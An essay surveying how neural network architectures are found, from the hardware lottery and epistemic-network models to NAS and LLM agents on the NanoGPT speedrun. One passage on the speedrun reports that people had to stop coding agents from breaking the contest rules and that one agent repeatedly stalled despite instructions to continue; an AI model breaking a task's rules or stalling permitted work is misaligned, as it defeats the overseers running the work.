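A good design can also lose because it runs badly on the machines people have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

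Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were poor at doing many simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors, developed for games and film, turned out to be good at it, and researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognize cats in images. A year later, another paper reported doing the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

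Capsule networks may be a more recent case. Their inventors designed them to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, which work best on large matrix multiplications. That makes capsule networks expensive to test at scale. But Hooker concedes it is hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be very good.

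Software can have the same effect. In the retest by Narang and colleagues, a design called product key memory lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.798, a larger gain than RMSNorm's. But it completed only 0.25 training steps per second, against 3.5 for the baseline, and the researchers attributed much of its extra computation to an inefficient implementation. Few people would adopt a design that slow, and someone would have to write better code to find out how fast it could run.

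Preferring designs that suit current chips can be reasonable. A company that has to train a model next month should care about speed on the chips it owns, and Vaswani and colleagues chose attention partly because it can process all tokens at once. The problem is that a design's popularity then affects the next generation of chips. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers prefer to build for designs that people already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a way of generating text that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

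### Gains that appear only at scale

Developers usually test new designs on small models first. Hugging Face's rule for SmolLM3 was to drop any change that made a small model perform worse. This rule makes sense if designs that do badly at small scale also do badly at large scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt it. They measured each improvement by the computing it saves, so a design that reaches the same loss with a fifth of the computing is a fivefold gain. The LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

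Later refinements, such as new activation functions and normalization, mostly improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. Undoing four of them at once barely changed how quickly the model improved with scale. By this estimate, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress the researchers could explain, measured logarithmically.

Some designs could therefore lose in a small test and win in a large one. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the baseline at 10¹⁷ operations, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. It matches the baseline at 10¹⁸ operations and is 16 times as efficient at 10²², but a group that tests only at 10¹⁷ will drop it.

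AttnRes could be a mild example. Moonshot proposed it and used residual connections of this kind in Kimi K3, where Raschka described a small but consistent gain. Zhao, Lu and colleagues retested it and found it among the worst of the 19, although they had checked their code against the original description. The difference in scale is one possible reason, but Kimi K3 also uses expert layers and a different training recipe, so the two results don't isolate the effect of scale.

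The evidence for a general problem is weaker than the large numbers make it seem. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, and the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond their data. The Transformer also beat the LSTM at small scale, so a small test would not have rejected it. Nobody has a list of the designs that small tests wrongly rejected, because identifying such a design requires running the large test.

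Their experiments also show a problem with testing changes separately, as most papers do. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, but combining the changes in one model produced a 7.9-fold gain. Even if each paper's figure is correct for its own baseline, a model that combines all the changes can improve less than those figures predict.

### When everyone agrees too soon

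A community can also settle on the wrong design because its members share their results too widely. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think best, so two of them test the new one.

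Suppose the new treatment is better, but both researchers testing it get mildly discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once all four researchers have shared their results, the most optimistic one's estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tests it again, so the error goes undiscovered. If that researcher had seen only their own result, the estimate would have been about 0.56 and the tests would have continued.

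Zollman simulated larger groups and varied who could see whose results. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed fastest, but groups with fewer connections more often settled on the better option. In the less connected groups, an unlucky result misled only the members who saw it, so somebody was usually still testing the new method when better evidence arrived.

If two well-known labs report that an alternative to attention disappoints, other groups may stop working on it. If the labs were wrong, further work on standard attention won't reveal the mistake.

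However, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the effect appears only when learning is hard, with few researchers, little data per round and small differences between the options. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option to 51%, the less connected groups of six had an advantage of only about two percentage points, and at 53% the advantage disappeared.

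In those simulations, each researcher made 1,000 attempts per round, so chance moved the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The effect disappeared once the true difference was about twice that. Gains in architecture research fall on both sides of this threshold. QK-Norm's gain at 1.2 billion weights was 2.5 times the noise floor, so a few honest retests should settle whether it helps. A gain of 0.001 would be half the noise floor, and a couple of unlucky runs could easily end that line of research. The comparison is rough and covers only random error. More runs won't help if every group tests a design with the same unsuitable recipe.

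Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that mechanisms that keep several approaches alive can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

### Does adoption correct publication's errors?

The usual reply is that publication doesn't need to be reliable. Journals and conferences let through many weak designs, but model builders try the published designs, and only the good ones last.

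Narang and colleagues used this argument to support their own result, reasoning that more people would have adopted the modifications if they transferred easily. Later adoption largely matched their controlled 2021 retest. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and expert layers did well in the retest and are now common in large open models. The Evolved Transformer and the Universal Transformer did poorly and are not part of the standard template. The retest itself may have influenced what people adopted, though.

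Several models can use the same component without each being a separate test of it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that Llama's design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. If the later teams copied a component without running an ablation, their success shows only that it does no serious harm, which is much weaker evidence than a gain over the alternative.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that, in research on drugs and genes, claims from centralized communities, where a few scientists worked together on several papers, were much less likely to replicate. Those scientists tended to use the same methods and cite the same literature, so their experiments weren't independent. It is unknown whether the same holds for architectures.

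Some adopted choices are probably close to arbitrary. SwiGLU and GeGLU differ only in the curve inside the gate. Their final losses in the 2021 retest were 1.789 and 1.792, and at 1.2 billion weights their accuracies differed by 0.0005, a quarter of the noise floor. The field had good evidence for gates, but its preference for SwiGLU looks more like Hull's drift than selection, and the choice hardly matters in practice because both work.

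Wrongly rejected designs are a bigger problem than wrongly adopted ones. A bad component may make a model perform worse than expected, which gives someone a reason to look for the cause, but a team that ignores a good component can't see the mistake in its own results. Adoption is therefore much better at removing useless designs than at recovering good ones that failed an early test.

Errors can take years to correct, even in widely adopted methods. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They underestimated how much text large models need, partly because they worked with small models, where the error had little effect. In 2022 another team published a better rule, known as Chinchilla after the team's model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets, switching from the old rule to the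 new one was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing, though they don't know how many developers had followed the old rule.

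## What automated searches take from human research and give back

Search programs start from the parts that researchers have already published and adopted. People choose which operations a program may combine, the fixed skeleton around them, and how to train each candidate. Researchers then adopt some of what the programs find, and later programs start from those findings.

### Random search in a space that people built

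DARTS, a leading neural architecture search method of the late 2010s, treats the choice between operations as a continuous quantity and adjusts it during training. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, searched the same space of designs at random, with about as much computing. One version trains random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. The other trains a single shared network and uses it to score 2,000 random designs.

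The table shows results on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed LSTM with a special output layer | 54.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning with shared weights) | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
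| Random search as the DARTS team had run it | 59.4 |

Earlier papers had made random search look weak by giving it hardly any trials. The DARTS paper had tried only eight random designs on this task, while random search with early stopping tried more than 300 in two GPU-days, the same time DARTS took.

The automated methods scored too close together to rank. Random search with shared weights reached only 56.5 when Li and Talwalkar repeated it with other seeds, and the DARTS team had measured 58.6 rather than 56.3 for the ENAS design. The hand-designed network did best, although its output layer would probably have helped the searched designs too.

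In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) extended the comparison to eight NAS methods and five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight designs it had found and eight random designs from the same search space, all with the same training recipe. The searched designs were worse on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and the largest gain was 2.87%.

They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a low of 96.18% and a high of 97.56%. Training all 214 and keeping the best would gain only about half a point, on average, over picking one at random. Some of that gain would be luck, because changing the random seed moved a design's accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

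The credit for these results belongs mostly to the people who built the space. The searched and random designs came from the same space, used the same training recipe and scored almost the same, so the search strategy can't explain much of their accuracy. The recipe alone changed accuracy by more than three points. To find out which part of the space mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced its operations with deliberately inefficient ones, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed skeleton matters more than the operations a search picks to fill it.

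The evidence is narrow. At 97% accuracy there is little room to improve, so a harder task might have shown larger differences between the methods. Six of the eight were also DARTS variants that rely on shared weights, which give unreliable scores for architectures.

### Starting from the Transformer instead

Random search does far worse in a space with fewer human choices built in. The search in *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) assembled language models from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but the search could build it from them. 78% of random programs as long as a Transformer broke down within five minutes of training.

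The team therefore filled the starting population with copies of the 2017 Transformer and evolved them. This removed much of the human bias from the search space, but only by making the community's best design the starting point.

The search tried about 25,000 candidates. By shortening the runs and stopping weak candidates early, So and colleagues cut the average time per candidate from 24 hours to about 1.1 hours on one of Google's AI chips. At 500 million weights, the resulting design matched T5, a standard Transformer, with less than a quarter of the compute.

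Most of the gain came from two changes. One squares the output of ReLU, max(0, x), so an input of 3 gives 9 and a negative input still gives 0. The other adds a small convolution that mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the two tokens before it. The program had also made changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. People ran the ablations that separated the useful changes from the useless ones, and recommended a simpler version with only the two main changes.

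### Squared ReLU and Swish return to hand design

Squared ReLU was less of a departure from earlier work than the size of the search suggests. Researchers had already studied ReLU raised to various powers, though So and colleagues knew of no earlier success with it in Transformers. Squared ReLU is a special case of ReGLU, one of the gates that Shazeer, also a co-author of *Primer*, had tested a year earlier. ReGLU multiplies xU by max(0, xV), where U and V are tables of weights, and becomes squared ReLU when the two tables are equal.

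In a 2026 retest, Zhao and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with squared ReLU in a hand-designed model, and squared ReLU performed better at both sizes. The smaller result could easily be due to chance, since its p-value after correction is 0.35. Still, a function that does as well as SwiGLU without a gate is a useful discovery for a search.

*Primer* also contained an arrangement that people later proposed. Its program had moved one normalization step, so that the model normalized before attention but after the feed-forward layer. *Primer* reports that this change helped only in some cases and leaves it out of the recommended version. In 2025, researchers published HybridNorm, which has much the same arrangement and is one of the two designs that passed the corrected test in the smaller retest.

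Swish, the activation function inside SwiGLU, is the most widely used product of the automated searches described here. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) listed 25 functions of one number and 10 ways of combining two numbers. A single combination allows at most 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 formulas, few enough for a program to try them all. For longer formulas, they used reinforcement learning. The program tested each candidate by training a small image classifier that used it and recording the accuracy.

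The researchers chose the formula x · σ(βx), where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and β is a constant or a learned value. With β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −2 gives −0.24. The hand-written list of combinations already included σ(x₁) · x₂, so the program only had to fill in βx for x₁ and x for x₂.

People had already proposed the function itself. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged that Swish with β = 1 is the same as a unit that Elfwing and others had introduced for reinforcement learning. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) had found even earlier that it was usually better than ReLU but worse than GELU, the function used in GeGLU.

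The search contributed evidence that Swish was worth using. Swish beat ReLU on all nine models in the 2017 comparison, and three years later Shazeer used it in SwiGLU, which became part of the Llama template. But SwiGLU and GeGLU perform almost identically, so hand-built models would probably be about as good today if nobody had run the search.

### Language models with a library of papers

In newer systems, a language model writes the code for each candidate architecture, so people no longer have to list the permitted operations and instead supply research literature. Two of the largest are ASI-Arch (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and Genesys (*Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025).

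| | ASI-Arch | Genesys |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 1,773 experiments | 1,162 designs, of which 1,062 trained |
| Model sizes (weights) | 20 million, then 340 million and 1.3 billion | 14 million to 350 million |
| Human literature | About 100 papers, condensed into about 150 entries | 297 papers with code, plus tools for searching papers and the web |
| Reported result | 105 state-of-the-art designs | Best designs ahead of GPT-2, Mamba2 and others on 6 of 9 benchmarks |

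ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In each round, a language model changes an earlier design and writes the code. The system trains the result, and another model analyses what went wrong. The system then retrieves the three library entries closest to that problem for use in the next proposal.

Of the 1,773 small models, 1,350 beat DeltaNet by the system's criteria, which include a language model's rating of the design. About 150 designs advanced to a test at 340 million weights, and 105 of those beat the existing designs. The 76% success rate in the small test is suspiciously high compared with the rate in retests of human designs. Either DeltaNet was easy to improve or many useless changes passed the small test.

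Xu and colleagues trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion weights. The best raised average accuracy over 14 tasks by 0.97 points and the weakest by 0.07, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. If the noise was similar to that in Zhao and colleagues' retest, which had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, the largest gain is probably real and the smallest can't be distinguished from noise. All five also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. A DeltaNet model trained for as long might have closed some of the gap.

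The 105 winning designs clustered around gating and convolutions, which researchers already used widely. The search started from a DeltaNet configuration that already included short convolutions and the Swish function with β = 1. Xu's team had a language model classify the source of each idea in the designs. It attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the human library and 38.2% to the system's own experiments, and classified 10.1% as original. Among the winners, it attributed 44.8% to the system's own experiments and classified only 6.6% as original.

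The team later let an AI system choose and summarize the literature as well, though people had still written the papers. After 120 results, the best score with this library was 2.55. Two runs with the library that people had prepared reached 2.52 and 2.43, so the AI-made library did at least as well.

Genesys imitates more of the research process. One agent proposes changing an earlier design or combining two, and another reviews the proposal much as a referee would. Other agents write the code one part at a time and check it. The system trains many designs at 14 million weights and promotes fewer to each larger size, so a design can't reach the largest size on one lucky score.

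Evolutionary search is still useful even when an automated search can draw on the literature. Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's proposals improve a design quickly until the gains level off, and that evolutionary search then improves it further. They argue that each proposal is nearly an independent guess, so the model doesn't systematically test how several choices interact.

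### From one agent to a research community

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published results from a simple system called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that a coding agent spent two days modifying a 630-line program that trains a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of about 3%. Larry Dial, the speedrun contestant, expected a similar rate of one good idea after about twenty bad ones. Together, the 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster, so at least some of them transferred to that model.

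Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered methods that companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the old NAS was "totally useless by comparison", because the new agent can write any code, learns from its earlier experiments and has access to the internet. Internet access helps the agent largely because it provides other people's research.

Autoresearch follows a single path, like one student working alone. Karpathy next wants to emulate a research community, with many agents testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ideas on larger ones, while people "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

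*AutoScientists* (2026) applied a team of agents to the autoresearch task and lowered prediction error on validation data from 0.998 to 0.978 bits per byte in 75 experiments. The agents also produced a document listing the directions they had rejected and their explanation for each failure, which human papers rarely include.

Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, simulated the social side of research. Their community has 16 virtual labs, which design networks that approximate the solutions of physics equations. Labs review one another's designs and cast votes that work like citations. Highly cited labs start new labs that follow their direction, and labs that nobody cites disappear.

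Loo and Braga-Neto ran each simulation twice, once with a language model making the proposals and reviews and once with simple rules in its place. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on all five problems, but the designs differed. The language model combined several families of design in 99.8% of its decisions, partly because it was instructed to preserve diversity, while the rule-based communities often settled on a single family. The combined designs had fewer weights than the rule-based ones on only two of the five problems, although Loo and Braga-Neto describe them as economical. All the labs worked with the same five types of building block, which people had invented.

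### Two weeks on the NanoGPT speedrun

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave language-model agents the code for one human NanoGPT speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even with detailed descriptions of what had changed between the two.

By May 2026 agents were also setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a two-week experiment on a separate track of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. This track fixes the architecture and the data, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents search rather than about architectures.

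Prime Intellect used two coding agents, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Together they completed about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 processors. The table shows how many steps each agent's best method needed.

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| After the agents exchanged notes | – | 3,205 |
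| Every idea has to be new | No gain | No gain |
| Continued from earlier results | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Continued again | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The human record was 2,990 steps, so the best agent beat it by 60 steps, or 2%. The final result combined several published techniques, including variants of Muon that human contestants had posted in the preceding weeks. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

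The clearest evidence for this comes from the stage that required new ideas. The agents had to check every idea for novelty before testing it, and none of the ideas improved on the baseline. But this was a single attempt with two models, and some of the ideas may have failed because the agents sometimes gave up on promising methods before adjusting the learning rate.

People intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing, a job that a monitoring agent later took over. In other cases, they stopped an agent from breaking the rules, told it to leave a method it had spent too long on, or restarted it. Early on, the agents treated 3,500 steps as the final target, and Prime Intellect made an important correction by telling them to keep improving on each new record.

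Claude Code often stopped to ask for directions despite instructions to continue, and lost about 22 hours this way in the independent search. But one restart unexpectedly helped, because the relaunched agent downloaded the latest human proposals and found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became part of its record-setting method. Neither agent had reliably checked for new proposals during a run.

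Both agents also tended to add components and rarely tried removing them. When Claude Code tested removals thoroughly, its best result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record.

### Results from newer models

Prime Intellect later published a larger comparison, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the same track. It measures how much each model closed the gap between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record, which had by then fallen to 2,600. This table shows some of the results.

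| Model and agent software | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

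Fable 5's result would have beaten the human record from May by 264 steps. But the human record had fallen by 390 steps in the meantime, so the agent was still 126 steps behind. The comparison also doesn't show how much the human contestants relied on AI, so the label "human" is uncertain.

The final results exaggerate the differences between models because some ran much longer than others. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. Conditions also matter a lot, as GPT-5.5's two results show. In May, it got down to 2,950 steps over several stages, with access to recent human proposals and another agent's notes. In its 1.1-day run for the later table, it got down to only 3,234.

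The agent software also affects the search. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes software that gives a model a workspace for small experiments outside the contest's training program, such as testing an optimizer on artificial data. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran about six times as many of these experiments per training run with this software as with Claude Code. An agent that can reject a bad idea with a small experiment needs fewer full trials, as does a theorist who can reject one on paper.

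Agents hold the record in at least one similar contest. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) introduces a speedrun for models that make predictions from tables of data, and reports that its best result came from an autoresearch loop.

### Published ideas and human steering

Search programs build on ideas that people have published, and people steer them by setting goals, suggesting directions and restarting them when they get stuck. These two kinds of help can be hard to separate. Prime Intellect, for example, restarted Claude Code only to get it working again, but the restart also led the agent to a new human idea.

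Steering is easiest to study in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), because the experiment has a complete record of interventions. One agent spent about ten weeks improving an unusual image classifier. It proposed and tested about 100 changes, one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. A single early idea supplied roughly 80% of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10.

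The agent then went through dozens of ideas with little progress. It recovered after people gave it access to published papers and let it change the code, not just the settings. Because they made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the papers helped.

The record lists only nine interventions, including the original instructions and the decision to stop, but some of them shaped the research considerably. At one point the instructions suggested five example directions, and the agent later tried versions of all five. Safdar and Saadeldin also blame their own procedure for the agent's preference for small, safe changes. The procedure required the agent to discard any change that didn't immediately improve the score, which would have excluded two of the steps that led to ConvNeXt.

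People seem to be steering automated searches less. Most human interventions in the May speedrun were status checks, which a monitoring agent could do. People are also letting agents choose the search strategy. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues let a coding agent decide which earlier attempts to revisit and when to change direction. They cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. Their system did better than earlier ones on tasks in mathematics, biology and programming, though they didn't test it on neural architectures.

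There is much less sign that the dependence on published ideas is shrinking. In October, *Athanor* (2026) reported that four agents had turned a base language model into a capable assistant in 104 hours, for about $12,000. The agents raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own version. They did this by combining known methods, and the clearest limit on their work was the lack of diversity in their ideas. The agents were training an existing model further rather than designing an architecture, but the result matches the lack of original ideas among ASI-Arch's winners and the failed novelty stage of the speedrun.

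Fable 5's later result could be an exception. It closed most of the gap to the human record, but the summary table doesn't show how many of its ideas came from other contestants.

Language models learn from published papers during training, so cutting off an agent's access to papers wouldn't establish whether its findings came from its own trials. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent rediscovered several well-known results, but it may have partly recalled them from training. It also reversed a standard design choice that didn't suit its unusual classifier. That is better evidence that it learned from its own trials, because the literature supports the standard choice.

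Human researchers depend on published ideas too. A strict novelty rule would have excluded the imported and adapted ideas behind most of the progress in the original speedrun. But the human contestants also produced Muon, which the agents in Prime Intellect's May experiment started from and never replaced.

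## Whether "human or automated" is a false choice

It is hard to say whether SwiGLU is a human or an automated design. Shazeer built it by hand around Swish, which a program had picked from formulas that people had listed and which other people had already proposed. Cases like this suggest that "human or automated" is a false choice. The argument runs as follows:

1. The research community and an automated search both propose variants, score them and keep some.
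2. What a search finds depends on its space, its budget, its scoring and its selection, whoever makes the proposals.
3. Each process relies on the other's results.
4. So the two don't differ in kind, and comparing them means comparing their budgets and starting points.

These reasons support the strong claim that the research community is itself an architecture search, and some researchers have come close to saying so. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) compares the field's work on image recognition to stochastic gradient descent, with each new architecture as one noisy step. *Exploring the Intersection between Neural Architecture Search and Continual Learning* (2022) describes hand design as "educated intuition" combined with tedious trial and error.

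All three premises are plausible, but each faces a serious objection.

### What the word "search" predicts

Both processes propose, score and keep variants, but this similarity may be uninformative, because almost any kind of progress fits that description. Calling architecture research a "search" is useful only if it helps us predict something about that research that we wouldn't otherwise expect.

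If the research community acts as an architecture search, its winning designs should look worse when somebody tests them again. Suppose the true effects of the variants researchers try are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the noise floor is also 0.002. Then, on average, only half of the winner's apparent gain is real. The best of 20 variants would appear to gain 0.0053 but gain only 0.0026 in a retest, and the best of 1,000 would drop from 0.0092 to 0.0046. A theorist who derives one design, trains it once and publishes the result regardless should see no such drop on average.

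The size of the loss depends on the number of trials, the noise and the spread of true effects. Once we know those, knowing whether a student or a program ran the trials doesn't help us predict the loss. The retests are limited but consistent with this. Most of the hand-made modifications showed no clear gain when other groups retrained them, and neither did the Evolved Transformer.

If the word fits, a search confined to one space should also find less and less per trial, and recover when somebody widens the space. The evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues report that the number of winning designs in ASI-Arch grew almost in a straight line over 1,773 experiments, and conclude that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But they counted designs that beat a fixed set of older ones, so a program that learned nothing and beat them at a constant rate would also produce a straight line.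 A better measure is the quality of the best designs so far. The average score of ASI-Arch's top 50 designs rose quickly over the first 400 experiments and slowed after about 900. Part of that slowdown comes from the scoring formula, which compresses large gains, and the underlying loss and accuracy kept improving.

So the premise isn't empty, though it says nothing about which designs will win.

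### Who proposes still matters

The weakest of the three premises is that results depend on the space, budget, scoring and selection, "whoever makes the proposals". Two searches can share all four and still succeed at very different rates.

Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary program. Both used the same language model and had 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37.4% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-Arch's lowest loss was 4.10, against 4.35 for OpenEvolve and 4.39 for the baseline.

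Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the proposer more directly in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They set up 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as researchers, each with a background in a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. The AI team had 80 rounds to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a descendant of DeltaNet. In each round, one researcher proposed a change and two reviewers checked it. If the change passed, another agent wrote the code and the system trained a model with 150 million weights.

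The score was the average gain over the baseline in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving facts from a long text, with each gain first divided by its typical variability. Liu, An and colleagues then removed one feature of the team at a time.

| Team | Best score |
|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 |
| Researchers take turns in a fixed order, rather than by past success | 0.76 |
| Researchers keep no private notes | 0.56 |
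| Researchers have no disciplinary backgrounds | 0.54 |

The full team won despite training fewer designs (63) than the other teams (65 to 68). The team without backgrounds found its best design in round 22, while the full team found its best in round 68. Each row describes a single search, so some of the differences may be luck.

Neither experiment supports the old contrast, though, because all the proposers were machines, and within each experiment they ran on the same language model. If two teams of identical machines can differ this much, we can infer little about the hit rate of proposals from the fact that a machine made them. The premise needs to include proposal quality among the things a search depends on. The amended premise would still support the conclusion unless people have some skill at proposing that no program can match. People may have had such a skill until recently, since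 none of the ideas that passed the novelty check in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment worked. But a gap in hit rate can close, so it is weak evidence that human and automated search differ in kind.

The value of a human proposer may depend on how much time and computing is available. *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (2019) interviewed four experts about the role of people in architecture search. All four thought that with clean data and enough time and computing, a person would not improve on an automated search. Three added that when resources are limited, a person can help by pointing the search towards a promising region. One remarked that "the human can also be the controller", a role that other systems give to an algorithm. The sample is tiny, but the experts' view fits the arithmetic of hit rates, since good judgement saves the most time and computing when each trial needs a lot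 of them.

### People also change the goal and the space

NAS programs have to use the search space and goal that people give them, while researchers can decide halfway through that the space is too small or that they have been measuring the wrong thing.

Changing a search's goal can greatly change its result. Liu, An and colleagues repeated their search with language modelling as the only target and everything else unchanged. The winning design was better at predicting the last words of passages from novels, with a perplexity of 46.4 instead of 52.3. It was worse at common-sense reasoning (42.3% against 43.3%) and retrieval (26.7% against 29.8%), and even slightly worse on Wikipedia text, which was part of the target.

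The best reply about the space is that changing it can be a search too. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) treated whole spaces as the variants. The researchers started with AnyNet, a space that puts few limits on a network's structure. At each step they looked for a design principle that would make the networks in the space simpler or better on the whole, and narrowed the space accordingly. The final space, RegNet, contains only networks with a regular structure. The researchers describe the method as similar to step-by-step manual design, but "elevated to the population level".

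This shows that revising a search space can follow the same loop as revising a network, but it doesn't show that programs do it, because people made the revisions. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019) tested networks with random connections. Three of them scored 79.0% or 79.1% on ImageNet, against 77.1% for the hand-designed ResNet-50, which uses a similar amount of computation. But people had designed the random process that generated the connections. The researchers concluded that machine learning "has not been automated", because human design had only moved from the network to the generator.

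The reply works less well for goals. A search can compare two spaces by which contains better networks, but it can't compare two goals without a further goal to judge them by, so someone eventually has to supply one. So far, people have done this in every search described here. This is a real difference between people and programs, but it concerns only one part of the job, and hand-designed and searched architectures can both serve goals that people chose.

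### Relying on each other doesn't make two things alike

Even if each relies on the other's results, it doesn't follow that the two processes are alike. Hospitals and drug companies depend on each other, but they are different kinds of organization.

Hand designers would have lost little without automated search, but automated search has depended heavily on hand design. O'Reilly's *What is neural architecture search?* calls NAS "not fully automated" because its search spaces start from human designs. Without those designs, the programs would have had almost nothing to start from.

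That may be starting to change. Xu and colleagues had ASI-Arch summarize its 105 winning designs as a set of rules, then apply those rules to three other model families at 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in the GLA family and by 0.35 and 0.14 points in the other two. The smaller gains could be noise, and the underlying ideas still came largely from human papers, but one automated search did build on another's findings.

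Dependence does support the other half of the conclusion, that a comparison must account for starting points. If a program starts with the Transformer and improves it by 1%, the program deserves credit for the improvement but not for the Transformer.

The argument shows that human and automated design have a lot in common as searches, and that "human" or "automated" alone is not enough to describe how a design came about. It doesn't quite establish that the two processes are the same in kind.

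### Five questions instead of one

We can describe a project better by asking who sets the goal and the search space, who proposes the variants, who runs the trials, who judges the results, and who decides whether to adopt the winner.

EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from Google, has different answers at different stages. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, first used a program to find a small base network called B0. The program looked for the design m with the highest value of

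accuracy(m) × (operations(m) / 400 million)^−0.07

People chose this formula, and it partly determines which network wins. Doubling the number of operations lowers the score by about 5%, so a network with 75% accuracy at 400 million operations ties with one that reaches 78.7% at 800 million. A larger exponent would have favoured smaller networks. The search space came from an earlier search for networks that run on phones, and B0 resembles the network that search produced.

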